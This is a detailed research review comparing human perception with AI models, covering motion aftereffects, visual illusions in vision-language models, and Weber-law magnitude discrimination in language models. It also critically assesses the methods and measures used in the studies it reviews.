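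Twenty-two people watched stripes drift left or right, first for 30 seconds and then for three seconds at a time. They then saw an object for 100 milliseconds and clicked where its centre had been. The researchers also recorded from the inferior temporal (IT) cortex of monkeys, a brain area important for recognising objects. They trained a linear decoder to read the object's position from the neurons' activity before any adaptation, then applied the same decoder, unchanged, to activity recorded after adaptation.

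They tested the networks in a similar way. In five image networks, they simulated fatigue by gradually reducing activity at rates measured in the monkeys' neurons. They showed SlowFast and ConvRNN, which process video, moving stripes followed by the still object. The table gives the object's horizontal position after leftward motion minus its position after rightward motion, in degrees of visual angle. An aftereffect like the human one gives a positive number.

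| Observer | Difference in position |
| --- | --- |
| People | 0.33° |
| Monkey IT neurons | 0.84° |
| Five image networks with simulated fatigue | −0.0002° to 0.0018° |
| SlowFast | 0.019° |
| ConvRNN | −0.0016° |

In the monkey data, the decoded position shifted by 0.71° after rightward motion, but the 0.14° shift after leftward motion was not statistically significant.

An ordinary image network can't show this illusion because it keeps no trace of earlier images, so its failure is not evidence about what it has learned. The simulated fatigue made the decoded positions less reliable, about as much as adaptation did in the neurons, but did not shift them consistently. Weaker responses alone are therefore not enough to produce the illusion.

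The video networks are the real test, but the evidence from them is less settled. SlowFast's shift is in the same direction as the human one but only about 6% as large. If its published standard deviation (0.024°) describes variation across the 40 test images, the shift is about five standard errors above zero. An earlier conference abstract from the same group, *Motion adaptation induced object position bias in macaque IT and SlowFast video recognition models* (2024), reported that SlowFast showed a bias similar to the monkeys'. The result may therefore depend heavily on the details of the test.

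Yakubovskaya and colleagues also applied the change that adaptation caused in the neurons to the networks' features, and the decoded positions then shifted as they do in people. This shows that the features can represent such a shift, which is unsurprising because the researchers copied the change from neurons that already showed the shift.

### Grouping without illusions

Gestalt psychology studies how people organise what they see into wholes, for example by grouping dots of the same colour. A network can do well on a grouping task without organising the image as people do. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, Athreya and Malladi (2026) gave 45 models four tasks with published human data or known human limits: recognising silhouettes, picking the odd one out among coloured marks, picking the odd one out among objects, and counting the differently coloured groups in a field of dots.

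On the silhouettes, 34 models were more accurate than people. Only four of those, all commercial and led by Claude Opus 4.6, matched the error consistency between people. Across all 45 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and error consistency was only 0.38. Models that grouped as people do on one task often didn't on another. When counting colour groups, people reach a limit between 6 and 12 colours, and no family of models reproduced this limit.

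The claim that accuracy and human-likeness can diverge is convincing, but the silhouette ranking is weakly supported. It rests on 80 images, far fewer than the 1,000 trials that Klein and colleagues recommend, and some models may score low partly because they make fewer mistakes than people. Filled silhouettes are also an undemanding test of closure, the Gestalt principle of completing incomplete shapes, because their outlines are already complete.

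### A shared rule or shared images?

A network that shows a human illusion doesn't necessarily follow the same heuristic as people. *The Rotating Snakes Illusion Is a Straightforward Consequence of Nonlinearity* (Bach and Atala-Gérard, 2020) reproduces the illusion with simple motion detectors whose responses level off at high values. The model doesn't predict future frames and has no parameters to fit. It also predicted that certain grey values would reverse the illusion, as they do in people. The fact that PredNet also reproduces the illusion therefore isn't good evidence that the human illusion comes from prediction.

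A more modest explanation is that people and networks have adapted to the same kinds of image. *But Still It Moves* uses a small trained network to investigate motion illusions and attributes how people see motion to the statistics of still images. Shared image statistics probably contribute, since averaging neighbouring pixels is a good way to remove noise only if those pixels are related.

But they can't be the whole explanation. Gomez-Villa and colleagues trained the noise-removal and blur-removal networks on the same photographs, yet the two showed the grey Dungeon illusion in opposite directions. The task must matter too, unless the difference arose by chance during training. The ten PredNets had the same task, design and video, and still gave different results. An illusion in a single trained network may therefore be weak evidence even about other networks of its kind.

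The evidence for a shared heuristic would be stronger if an illusion grew, shrank and reversed under the same conditions in people and in several separately trained networks. To test the role of image statistics, researchers could retrain the same network architecture on images with altered statistics, such as photographs in which neighbouring pixels are less alike, and see whether the illusion changes as predicted.

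### Is it a fault to lack an illusion?

Neuroscience News' *Optical Illusion Exposes Blind Spot in AI Vision* (2026) presents the missing aftereffect as a gap to close and argues that AI systems need human-like perceptual computations to work safely with people. This argument seems wrong for many purposes. A robot reaching for a cup needs the cup's real position, and shifting its estimate by a third of a degree would only make it less accurate.

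But an illusion can be a side effect of something useful. *Canonical circuit computations for computer vision* attributes the motion aftereffect to neurons that adjust their sensitivity in response to recent input, which could help a vision system cope when conditions change. A network without the aftereffect may lack this ability, or it may cope in some other way. Testing the network under changing conditions would be a better way to find out than testing it on the illusion. Likewise, a network that does not show the checker-shadow illusion may be outputting pixel values correctly, which is a problem only if it also mistakes a white car in the shade for a grey one.

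*Illusions in Humans and AI* (Yang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) argues that some illusions are worth copying, such as Mach bands, which exaggerate the contrast at edges and help radiologists notice faint boundaries between tissues. A network could detect the same boundaries without exaggerating them, as long as its features keep the small difference in brightness. The case for copying is stronger when a system has to predict what people will do. For example, the paper mentions converging road markings that make drivers feel they are going faster, so that they slow down. A driverless car should predict that the car in front will brake at these markings, though it doesn't need to have the illusion itself.

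Having an illusion can be a more serious problem for a network than lacking one. Watanabe and colleagues warn that illusions in deployed networks could cause dangerous errors. *Motion illusion-like patterns extracted from photo and art images using predictive deep neural networks* (Kobayashi, Kitaoka and colleagues, 2022), from members of the same group, reports tests of their networks on 1,500 images. The networks sometimes predicted motion in ordinary still pictures where people see none. A test limited to famous human illusions would miss such errors.

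## Visual illusions in vision-language models

A vision-language model can answer directly when asked which of two lines is longer, whereas an image classifier needs a trained decoder to report this. However, it is harder to tell where the vision-language model's answer comes from. Books and websites usually print the famous illusions next to an explanation, so a model has probably learned both. If it answers that the top Müller-Lyer line looks longer, the fins may have affected how it processes the image, or it may have recognised the figure and reproduced what people report. An answer that the lines are equal may likewise come from comparing them or from having learned that they are always equal in this figure.

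*The Illusion-Illusion* (Ullman, 2024) found early evidence that models recall famous illusions, by altering ten of them so that nothing illusory remained. For example, the Müller-Lyer lines had such different lengths that people could easily see which was longer, and an ordinary duck replaced the drawing that can be seen as a duck or a rabbit. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and a Gemini model treated most of the altered images as illusions, and nearly all of them when the prompt began with "In the following visual illusion". They also reported illusions in some plain control images. The exact rates are uncertain because Ullman used one image per version and scored the answers alone.

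### The instruction ladder

Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, set out to separate the two explanations in newer models. Watanabe, who also led the PredNet experiment, drew 25 illusions from scratch in three versions:

- The normal version shows the illusion.
- The reversed version changes the inducing elements so that the illusion favours the other answer. In the Müller-Lyer figure, the two lines swap fins. Where the question is yes/no, as in "do the lines look parallel?", this version is another form of the illusion with the same expected answer.
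- The control version removes whatever causes the illusion, so the correct answer is also how the picture looks.

The 300 images consisted of four drawings of each version, in different colours, sizes and positions. Watanabe asked about every image at eight rungs of an "instruction ladder". The table gives the wording for the Müller-Lyer lines.

| Rung | Information or question in the prompt |
| --- | --- |
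| −1 | A false fact: the line that should look shorter is slightly longer. Even so, which looks longer? |
| 0 | Which line looks longer? |
| 1 | The same question, with a warning not to be fooled by appearances |
| 2 | Which line is actually longer? |
| 3, 4, 5 | Which looks longer, given that this is an illusion (3), an illusion of length (4), or the Müller-Lyer illusion (5)? |
| 6 | The truth: the lines are the same length. Even so, which looks longer? |

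Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 answered with one word, such as "top", "bottom" or "same". Watanabe ran each model with and without thinking (written reasoning before the answer), used three paraphrases per rung and asked each question 16 times, for a total of 460,800 answers.

The share of answers that match the illusion is a poor measure by itself. A model may prefer the word "top", and "Even so, which looks longer?" shifts the response criterion towards naming a side. For the 13 illusions with two sides, Watanabe therefore ignored "same" answers and calculated:

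D = n_illusion / (n_illusion + n_other)

Here n_illusion is the number of answers, across both normal and reversed images, that name the side the illusion favours, and n_other is the number that name the opposite side. Suppose a model sees 100 normal images, in which the top line should look longer, and 100 reversed images, in which the bottom line should. If it always answers "top", its answers match the illusion on all of the normal images and none of the reversed ones, so D = 100/200 = 0.5, which means no effect.

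Suppose another model answers "top" 80 times, "bottom" 10 times and "same" 10 times on the normal images, and "top" 30 times, "bottom" 60 times and "same" 10 times on the reversed ones. Then D = (80 + 60) / (80 + 60 + 10 + 30) = 0.78. Using only the normal images would give 80/90 = 0.89, because the model's preference for "top" adds to the apparent effect of the illusion.

Reversal can't help with the 12 yes/no illusions, since the expected answer stays the same. For these, Watanabe subtracted the rate on the control images:

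Δ = share of illusion answers on normal and reversed images − share on control images

A model that reports movement in 95% of the illusion images and 95% of the controls gets a Δ of 0. If it reports movement in only 15% of the controls, Δ is 0.80. Watanabe called an effect stimulus-driven if the 95% confidence interval for Δ lay above 0, or if the interval for D lay above 0.5 and at least a tenth of the answers named a side.

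| | Haiku, thinking off | Haiku, thinking on | Sonnet, thinking off | Sonnet, thinking on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Illusion answers to the physical question (rung 2) | 13% | 3% | 0.4% | 0.6% |
| Illusion answers after the stated truth (rung 6) | 71% | 81% | 89% | 87% |
| Average D at rung 6 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Stimulus-driven effects at rung 6, out of 25 | 6 | 14 | 13 | 16 |

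The models gave almost no illusion answers when the question was about the physical fact, but gave them again whenever it was about appearance. Naming the illusion or stating the truth didn't help. Among the appearance questions, only the warning at rung 1 reduced illusion answers, and it worked best with thinking on.

The effects varied widely between figures. For Sonnet, D was 1.00 at rung 6 for the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures, so every answer that named a side matched the human illusion. Sonnet's D was about 0.5 for the Ponzo figure, in which converging lines make one of two equal bars look longer. Haiku without thinking had a D of 0.01 for colour contrast, so its answers almost always followed the inducing elements, but in the opposite direction to the human illusion.

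### A distorted estimate or a remembered description

If D is well above 0.5, the model's answer depends on the inducing elements in the picture. But those elements may not distort its estimate of length. The model could instead have learned that people see the line with outward fins as longer. It would then pick that line, and its answer would switch when the fins did. Watanabe acknowledges that the data can't distinguish a human-like illusion from learned descriptions of how such figures look.

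A psychometric function could test whether the fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion distort a model's estimate of length or the model is repeating a description of the illusion. An experimenter would lengthen the line with inward fins in small steps and record how often the model picks it as the one that looks longer. If the fins distort the model's estimate, its answers should switch once the real difference outweighs the distortion, as people's do. If the model is repeating a description, it should keep picking the line with outward fins well after that line has become obviously shorter.

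The effect of thinking gives some support to the learned description. Haiku's average D at the neutral rung was 0.54 without thinking and 0.79 with it. An illusion that arises while a model processes the image should not need written reasoning, whereas reasoning lets a model name the figure and recall what people see. But Haiku was also worse at ordinary comparisons without thinking. On control images in which one line, disc or grey really differed by 10%, it chose correctly 77% of the time, compared with 99% to 100% in the other three settings. It may have compared the images too poorly to show any illusion. Sonnet showed strong effects even without thinking.

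The responses to the false statement at rung −1 are also weak evidence that the models' estimates are distorted. On illusion images, 81% to 87% of the answers that named a side went against the false statement and with the illusion. On control images, Sonnet usually named the side that the statement favoured, so something about the illusion images overrode the statement, but that could be a remembered description of the illusion as well as a distorted estimate. With thinking turned off, Haiku tended to name the opposite side even on controls, apparently because it took "even so" as a hint that appearance and fact differ, so the wording alone may explain its answers on illusion images at this rung.

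### Illusion answers without an illusion

The clearest evidence of recall comes from the control images. In both models, with thinking on or off, four figures drew the illusion answer whether or not the picture contained the illusion:

- The Fraser figure consists of circles that look like a spiral because they are drawn like twisted cord. The models called it a spiral without the twist too.
- In the Kanizsa figure, three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. With the notches facing outwards, the models still reported a triangle 90% to 100% of the time.
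- The Pinna-Brelstaff rings and the Ouchi pattern seem to move. The models reported movement or shimmer in at least 94% of the answers about controls that lacked the feature responsible.

The models had evidently learned to answer from the overall layout of these figures. Before the main experiment, Watanabe examined summaries of the models' thinking and found that they named the illusion and its typical answer before answering.

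For the fifth figure, the Rotating Snakes, both models nearly always reported rotation in a control version where people see none. On the illusion images, Haiku named the same direction whichever way the pattern ran, but Sonnet with thinking named the direction that people see, with a D of 0.99 at the neutral rung. A single model can therefore recognise a figure from its layout and still use the details of the picture to choose a direction.

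Watanabe collected no human data, so some of the drawings may not fool people either. The Ponzo figure may be one of these. When Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) drew their own version for *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, only 28.9% of their participants saw a difference in length, so they dropped it. Sonnet's failure to show the Ponzo illusion may therefore reflect the drawing more than the model. Each illusion also had only eight illusion images, and asking about each one 16 times doesn't make the sample of images any larger. Both models come from one developer. Requiring one-word answers may also encourage stock answers.

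### Real differences inside famous figures

The correct answers at rung 2 have a weakness too, because a model could give them without comparing anything. In Watanabe's illusion images, the lines, circles or greys to compare were always equal, and real 10% differences appeared only in control images, which lacked the inducing elements. A model that recognised the Müller-Lyer figure and recalled that its lines are equal would therefore get the physical question right.

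In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) had already tested the missing condition on 15 older models. Their image set, VI-Probe, covers 27 variants of classic illusions. The targets are typically equal in the original images and really differ in the altered ones, by one of ten graded amounts. Matched controls show the same targets without the inducing elements. The researchers asked two opposite questions about each image, such as whether the circles are the same size and whether they are different sizes, and counted a model as correct only if it answered both correctly.

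They summarised the results with an "illusion multiplier":

R = drop in accuracy from original to altered illusions / drop from original to altered controls

| | Original illusion | Altered illusion | Original control | Altered control | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 96.6% | 52.2% | 1.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.5% | 20.9% | 92.1% | 50.2% | 1.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 89.0% | 49.2% | 1.01 |
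| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 83.8% | 61.6% | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 22.4% | 14.1% | 74.5% | 10.7% | 0.13 |

GPT-5's accuracy fell by 87.3 points on the illusions and 44.3 points on the controls, so R, the ratio of the two drops, is 1.97. Sun and colleagues interpret an R well above 1 as memory overriding vision, an R near 1 as competition between the two, and a low R as a sign of weak visual processing.

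These labels go beyond the evidence. A model that answered "same" to everything would lose 100 points of accuracy on both kinds of image, giving an R of 1 without any competition between memory and vision. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has a low R mainly because it got so few of the original illusions right that it had little accuracy to lose. Sun and colleagues interpret Claude Haiku 4.5's pattern as a sign that it relies more on the image, but Haiku may just have been more inclined to answer "different". It was less accurate than the larger Claude models on controls with equal targets and more accurate on controls with unequal ones.

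Comparing altered illusions with altered controls gives much better evidence. GPT-5 noticed a real difference between the targets in 52.2% of the controls but in only 4.5% of the illusion figures. The inducing elements might have made the targets harder to compare. A human-like illusion might also have cancelled out the real difference, but it should then have made the equal targets in the original figures look different, and GPT-5 called them equal almost every time. GPT-5 would produce both results if it recalled that the targets in these illusions are equal.

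Recall also depends on the illusion. Qwen3-VL-235B, a much larger relative of the last model in the table, answered correctly for 99% of the altered Müller-Lyer images but none of the altered Ebbinghaus images.

GPT-5 stayed between 0% and 5% correct on altered illusions at every strength of change, including changes that people reliably noticed. On the controls, its accuracy fell from 70% to 25% as the changes got stronger. A larger change should be easier to see, so the strength scale can't be a simple measure of visibility, and we can't use these curves to estimate a threshold.

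Sun and colleagues also added an instruction to ignore prior knowledge and judge only by "direct visual perception". On the size illusions, this raised GPT-5's accuracy on altered images from 2% to 66% but lowered it on the originals from 98% to 14%. The researchers conclude that GPT-5 could detect the differences all along and that the instruction made it rely on vision instead of recall. But under this instruction it was wrong about equal targets more often than it was right about unequal ones, so it may have been calling most targets different without detecting which ones were. It did not do this on the plain controls, where it still got every equal pair right.

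Watanabe's experiment suggests another explanation. Asking about appearance brought back the illusion answers, and a request to judge by direct perception is similar to a question about appearance. GPT-5 may have stopped recalling that the lines are equal and started reporting, from memory or otherwise, that they look different.

Another test showed only the inducing elements, such as the Müller-Lyer fins without the lines between them, and asked whether the two lines were equal. All the OpenAI and Google models gave the same answer as for the complete Müller-Lyer figure, which Sun and colleagues call pure hallucination. But the final answer had to be yes or no, so a model that noticed the missing lines couldn't say so there, and it might reasonably have compared the gaps between the fins. When the central circles were removed from the Ebbinghaus figure, GPT-5 repeated its usual answer, but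 the Claude and Qwen models did not.

### What people answer

Shinozaki and colleagues provide the human comparison that Watanabe's study lacks, though they tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. They asked separately about actual and apparent features, using both "genuine" illusions, in which the two differ, and "fake" ones, in which they match (for example, the circle that looks bigger really is bigger). The final set covered 14 illusions, and 52 people judged a representative selection of the images.

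On genuine illusions, GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75% of the images, compared with 62.5% for people's most common answers. But of the fake counterparts to the 21 genuine illusions it got right, it answered both questions correctly on only three. On 17 of the other 18, it correctly said that one target looked bigger (or longer, or darker) but wrongly said that the two were actually the same. Claude 3.5 made the same mistake on 16 of 17 images. People's most common answers to the fake illusions were all correct, so testing only genuine illusions could have wrongly suggested that GPT-4o understands illusions better than people do.

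Claude's errors may not have come from recalling the famous figures. It also wrongly answered "same" for 15 of the 17 matching control images, which had no inducing elements. A general preference for "same" would explain this better than recall. The prompt may have encouraged that preference by asking for the actual features "regardless of how it appears subjectively to you", which suggests that appearances may be misleading. GPT-4o was right about 11 of its 21 controls, so the inducing elements did affect its answers.

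### Giving the model tools

If models recall answers because they miss visual details, drawing and zooming tools should help. In *Seeing the Evidence, Missing the Answer*, Wang and Wang (2026) gave Gemini Flash models tools for drawing lines, cropping regions and placing crops side by side. They entered the system in a competition that used VI-Probe images and barred entrants from retraining their models or measuring the images automatically. Without tools, the models were nearly perfect on genuine illusions and well below chance on altered ones.

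The tools did not reliably correct this. To check whether a line was straight, the models usually drew a straight reference line in the right place. The tested line visibly curved away from the reference, but the models often still called it straight. If this description is accurate, better visual perception alone won't solve the problem, because recalled knowledge can also affect how a model gets from the evidence to its answer. However, Wang and Wang base the description on reading the models' transcripts and don't report how often this happened.

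Their other example is less convincing. The model dismissed a difference between two greys one step apart on a 256-level scale. Wang and Wang found that image compression can create differences of this size between identical colours, so ignoring them is often sensible.

They suspect that the bias comes from the training data, in which nearly every picture that looks like an illusion is one. This is plausible and would also explain the results on Watanabe's control images, but it remains untested. The obvious test would be to add altered illusions to a model's training data. Another competition entry, *Illusion-Aware Visual Preprocessing and Anti-Illusion Prompting for Classic Illusion Understanding* (2026), tries to make models compare rather than recall by preprocessing the images and using a separate prompt for each type of illusion.

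### How well current models see

Most of these experiments used models that have since been replaced. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The best five answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and every closely related version of a question.

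Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with it than with text and symbols. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had answered wrongly at least once. The mix of tasks therefore partly reflects what those models got wrong, and the 73% isn't an estimate of how errors are distributed in everyday use. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

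These errors don't all come from recall. One exam question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and no model can have memorised the answer. Models can therefore fail because they perceive the image poorly or because they rely on recall instead of the image, and a single wrong answer about a familiar object often doesn't show which happened.

### Which rule, and what it predicts

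The patterns of answers in the illusion experiments support different rules, which predict different failures.

| Pattern of answers | Rule it supports | Likely failure on new images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Illusion answer on control images too | Recognise the layout and give the figure's usual answer | Reports effects that a change of detail has removed |
| "Same" for unequal targets, mainly inside a famous figure | Recognise the figure and recall the physical fact | Misses real differences in anything that resembles the figure |
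| Answer switches sides with the inducing elements | Use those elements, through a distorted estimate or a learned description | Gives the illusion answer when the question is about appearance |
| "Same" for unequal targets even without inducing elements | Prefer "same" | Misses differences in any picture |

Recalling a physical fact is the most dangerous of these rules for a safety test, because it produces correct answers on familiar images. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much failure this recall can hide on images that are not illusions. Five models scored 100% when they had to identify and count parts of well-known things, such as the legs of animals or the stripes of a logo. The researchers then made small changes, such as giving a dog a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe. Average accuracy fell to 17%, and 76% of all answers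 were the wrong answer that the researchers had predicted from common knowledge.

Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the models could count better than their first answers suggested. Recalled facts were not the only cause of the errors, because models also made them on grids that the researchers had invented and that the models can't have memorised. In these grids, they often answered that an odd cell contained the number of marks implied by the surrounding pattern.

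Suppose a garage wants a model to check photographs for missing wheel bolts, and every wheel should have five. If 99% of the wheels in the test are intact, a model that answers "five" whenever it recognises a wheel scores 99% but finds none of the missing bolts. Adding more photographs of the same kind would only make that score look more reliable. The test should use pairs of photographs of the same wheel, with and without a bolt missing, and count a pair as correct only if the model gets both right, so that a model that always answers "five" scores zero.

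## Discrimination of magnitudes in language models

A language model that compares prices, doses or distances has to tell larger quantities from smaller ones. In people, this ability roughly follows Weber's law, which relates the smallest noticeable difference (ΔS) to the starting magnitude (S):

ΔS / S = k

The constant k is called the Weber fraction. If k is 0.1 for lifted weights, a person can just tell 110 g from 100 g, but needs 1,100 g to notice a difference from 1,000 g.

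A logarithmic internal scale would produce Weber's law. Suppose the internal response to a weight of S grams is log₁₀ S, and noise hides any step smaller than 0.041. The step from 100 g to 110 g is 0.041, as is the step from 1,000 g to 1,100 g, but the step from 1,000 g to 1,010 g is only 0.004. A linear scale would produce the same law if its noise grew in proportion to the magnitude, so thresholds alone can't show which scale an observer has.

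Written numbers produce similar effects in people, even though the digits are easy to read. As *The Representational Geometry of Number* (2026) explains, people pick the larger number faster from 1 and 9 than from 1 and 2, and faster from 1 and 2 than from 8 and 9.

There is also reason to expect a logarithmic scale in language models, because a system with limited capacity does best to devote it to the values it meets most often, and small numbers are far more common in text than large ones. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, by Jon-Paul Cacioli, counted about six million whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in web documents. The frequency of a number n fell roughly as n^−0.77, so 10 appeared about six times as often as 100.

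### The geometry of numbers

Cacioli's March 2026 study tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, and later added Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct. All three are small open models from 2024, so the results may not hold for current models.

Cacioli put each of 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences, such as "The number 50 is a quantity", and measured the distance between the model's internal activity for each pair of numbers. The distance between 10 and 20 should match the distance between 500 and 510 if the scale is linear, or between 500 and 1,000 if it is logarithmic.

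The logarithmic scale fitted better than the linear one in all 16 of the later layers of Llama and Mistral, for durations and distances as well as numbers. In Llama's best layers, the rank correlation with the predicted distances between numbers was 0.93 to 0.96 for the logarithmic scale and 0.51 to 0.69 for the linear one. The method can't distinguish a logarithm from other smooth curves that compress large numbers.

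In animals, judgements of magnitude also become more variable in proportion to the magnitude. Cacioli (2026), in *Same Geometry, Opposite Noise*, looked for this in the same data and found the opposite: the activity for larger numbers varied less between the five sentences. In Llama, the fitted trend implies that the variation along the main magnitude direction was about a quarter as large for 1,000 as for 1. Common numbers varied most, perhaps because they appear in more kinds of sentence. This variation comes from context rather than random noise, since a model's activity is the same every time it reads the same sentence.

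### From geometry to answers

In the behavioural tests, the models had to pick the larger of two quantities. The main task used different formats, such as "three dozen" and "twenty-eight". Chance accuracy was 50%.

| Quantities compared | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Numbers in different formats | 78.5% | 74.8% | 83.9% |
| Numbers in digits | 99.9% | 50.0% | 99.9% |
| Durations | 47.9% | 47.1% | – |
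| Distances | 49.7% | 50.0% | – |

On the main task, Llama's accuracy rose from 75.2% when the larger number was 1.05 times the smaller to 89.2% when it was three times as large. Cacioli estimated a Weber fraction of 0.20 for Llama and 0.18 for Qwen, both within the human range of 0.10 to 0.25. Mistral's was 0.53, and the absolute difference between the numbers predicted the model's accuracy better than their ratio did.

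The resemblance to people is weak. The 95% confidence interval for the Weber fraction runs from 0.04 to 0.36 for Llama and from 0.04 to 1.53 for Qwen. Llama's curve also has the wrong shape. If the threshold is 75% correct, an observer with a logarithmic scale, constant noise and a Weber fraction of 0.20 would score about 57% at a ratio of 1.05 and almost 100% at a ratio of 3. Llama scored higher than that on the hardest comparisons and lower on the easiest. Its errors at a ratio of 3 look more like lapses, perhaps from misreading an expression. The estimate of 0.20 corrects for a preference for one answer position, which may explain part of the mismatch.

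Llama and Mistral performed at chance on durations and distances despite their logarithmic geometry, and Cacioli concludes that such a geometry doesn't guarantee competence. The version of Llama without instruction tuning had an equally clear geometry for numbers and scored 50% on the main task, though it may have failed to follow the instruction.

The result for durations and distances has another possible explanation, because the task mixed units. To compare "1 year" with "200 days", a model has to convert one of them. Cacioli found that internal representations of the same quantity in two units were less similar than those of two different quantities in the same unit. Cacioli had preregistered a repeat with a single unit in case this happened, but didn't run it.

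Mistral's 50% score on digits is also doubtful evidence that it can't compare numbers. The score came from a preference for one answer position, which Cacioli attributes to a broken link between the model's representation of numbers and its answers. Yet in the study's causal experiment, Llama and Mistral both scored above 97% when comparing numbers in digits. The low score probably has more to do with how the question was put than with any missing ability.

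The third part of the study tested whether models represent small numbers more precisely than large ones, and found this pattern in Llama but not in Mistral or Qwen. The measure is hard to interpret because Cacioli defined precision as one divided by the distance between the activity for neighbouring numbers, but a larger distance should make numbers easier to tell apart. On a natural logarithmic scale, the distance shrinks from 0.69 between 1 and 2 to 0.11 between 9 and 10, so this "precision" would rise from 1.4 to 9.5. The numbers tested were also unevenly spaced, with a gap of 1 at the bottom of the range and 300 at the top.

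To test whether the models use the geometry, Cacioli found a direction in the internal activity along which the logarithm of magnitude increases, then shifted the activity along it during a comparison. In Llama's layer 5, where the geometry was weak, this changed the answer probabilities 4.1 times as much as a shift in a random direction. In layer 23, where the geometry was strongest, the ratio was only 1.2. Mistral's ratios were much closer together, at 2.9 in an early layer and 2.3 in a late one.

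Cacioli infers that the layers with the clearest geometry don't do the comparing. That may be right, but with 26 numbers and 4,096 dimensions, many directions fit the data perfectly, and the model may use a different one from the one tested. The model may also have finished the comparison before layer 23, in which case changing the activations later would have little effect.

### What else changes with a number

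An experimenter can lower a photograph's contrast without changing its content, but can't make a written number fainter. The experimenter can change the number's value instead, but this also changes its digits and often its tokens, the chunks of text a model processes. *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026) notes that Qwen models use one token per digit, while newer Llama models have a separate token for every number of up to three digits.

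The way a number is written affects how language models represent it. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, found a wider gap between one-digit and two-digit numbers than a logarithmic scale predicts, and a still clearer gap between two-digit and three-digit numbers. Llama showed the gap at 10 even though it reads both 9 and 10 as single tokens, so token count can't be the only cause.

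*MoMaTune* (2026) shows that the size of a change to a number can have little effect on how far a model's internal representation moves. The difference between 0.4271 and 0.5271 is 1,000 times the difference between 0.4271 and 0.4272, and about 900 times as large on a logarithmic scale. Yet across seven models, edits to the first digit moved the internal representation of a numerical record only 1.1 to 2.1 times as far as edits to the fourth.

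Language models can make wrong decisions when they treat numbers partly as strings of digits. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate the similarity of all pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. Logarithmic distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings on average. Adding edit distance, the number of characters that must change to turn one number into the other, raised this to 73%.

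The researchers then built a task in which the two kinds of distance favour different answers. The model must choose which of two test tubes of a compound, at 685 and 791 parts per million, is closer to a target of 785. 791 is much closer, but 685 shares more digits with the target. Llama-3.1-8B chose the tube with the similar digits 37% of the time, and 47% of the time with five-digit numbers. GPT-4o did so 0.02% and 0.41% of the time, respectively. The similarity ratings had therefore indicated which wrong answer a model might give, but how often models gave it varied enormously.

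Newer models are still limited in how well they compare numbers, and the limits differ between models. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 stays accurate on much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3, while GPT-5.4 is strongest on whole numbers. The paper attributes such differences to tokenisation, but these models also differ in many other ways.

Units add another cue. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven Qwen3 and Olmo 3 models on questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. They defined stimulus strength as a margin:

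margin = log r₁ − log r₂ + log s₁ − log s₂

Here r is the numeral and s the size of the unit. For 110 cm and 1.2 m, the margin is 2.04 − 0.08 − 2 − 0 = −0.04. It is negative because the second length is larger, and near zero because the two are close.

Accuracy was high at large margins and fell sharply near zero, so mixed units don't always reduce a model to chance. The exact margin explained 69% of the variation in how strongly Qwen3-4B-Base preferred one metric length over the other. Knowing only which numeral was larger and which unit was larger explained 82%. For nearly equal lengths, the figures were 2% and 76%, but the margin hardly varies there, so it couldn't have explained much.

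Sasaki and colleagues also replaced the internal activity associated with the two differences, and the answers changed as the rule predicted more often than under the alternatives they tested. The models seem to weigh two rough cues instead of converting the units exactly. This strategy works when the cues agree or the quantities are far apart, but it should cause errors on close comparisons where the larger numeral has the smaller unit.

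A model may also recall an answer instead of comparing magnitudes, as it does with famous illusions. For example, its training data may state that a mile is longer than a kilometre. Pairing the units with random numerals makes a memorised answer unlikely, but the model can still use the conversion rate it learned in training. Defining an invented unit in the prompt would remove that advantage.

### Combining noisy cues

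When two cues disagree slightly, an observer can reduce error by giving more weight to the more reliable one. For estimates from text and an image, with error variances σ²_text and σ²_image, the best weight for the text is:

w_text = (1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image)

This assumes unbiased, independent errors. If the typical error is 0.1 for the text and 0.2 for the image, the text gets a weight of 100/(100 + 25) = 0.8. Estimates of 0.50 from the text and 0.60 from the image then combine to 0.52.

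Noise should also pull estimates towards the values an observer expects. For example, an observer who gives a weight of 0.2 to the middle of the range (0.5) will estimate a true value of 0.9 as 0.82.

*Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) tested nine models for both effects. The models estimated a marker's position on a line, the ratio of two line lengths and the straight-line distance between the ends of a maze path. They received each problem as text, an image or both, along with their earlier trials. The researchers blurred some images to make them less reliable. In a fourth task, the models estimated how long a transcribed conversation had lasted.

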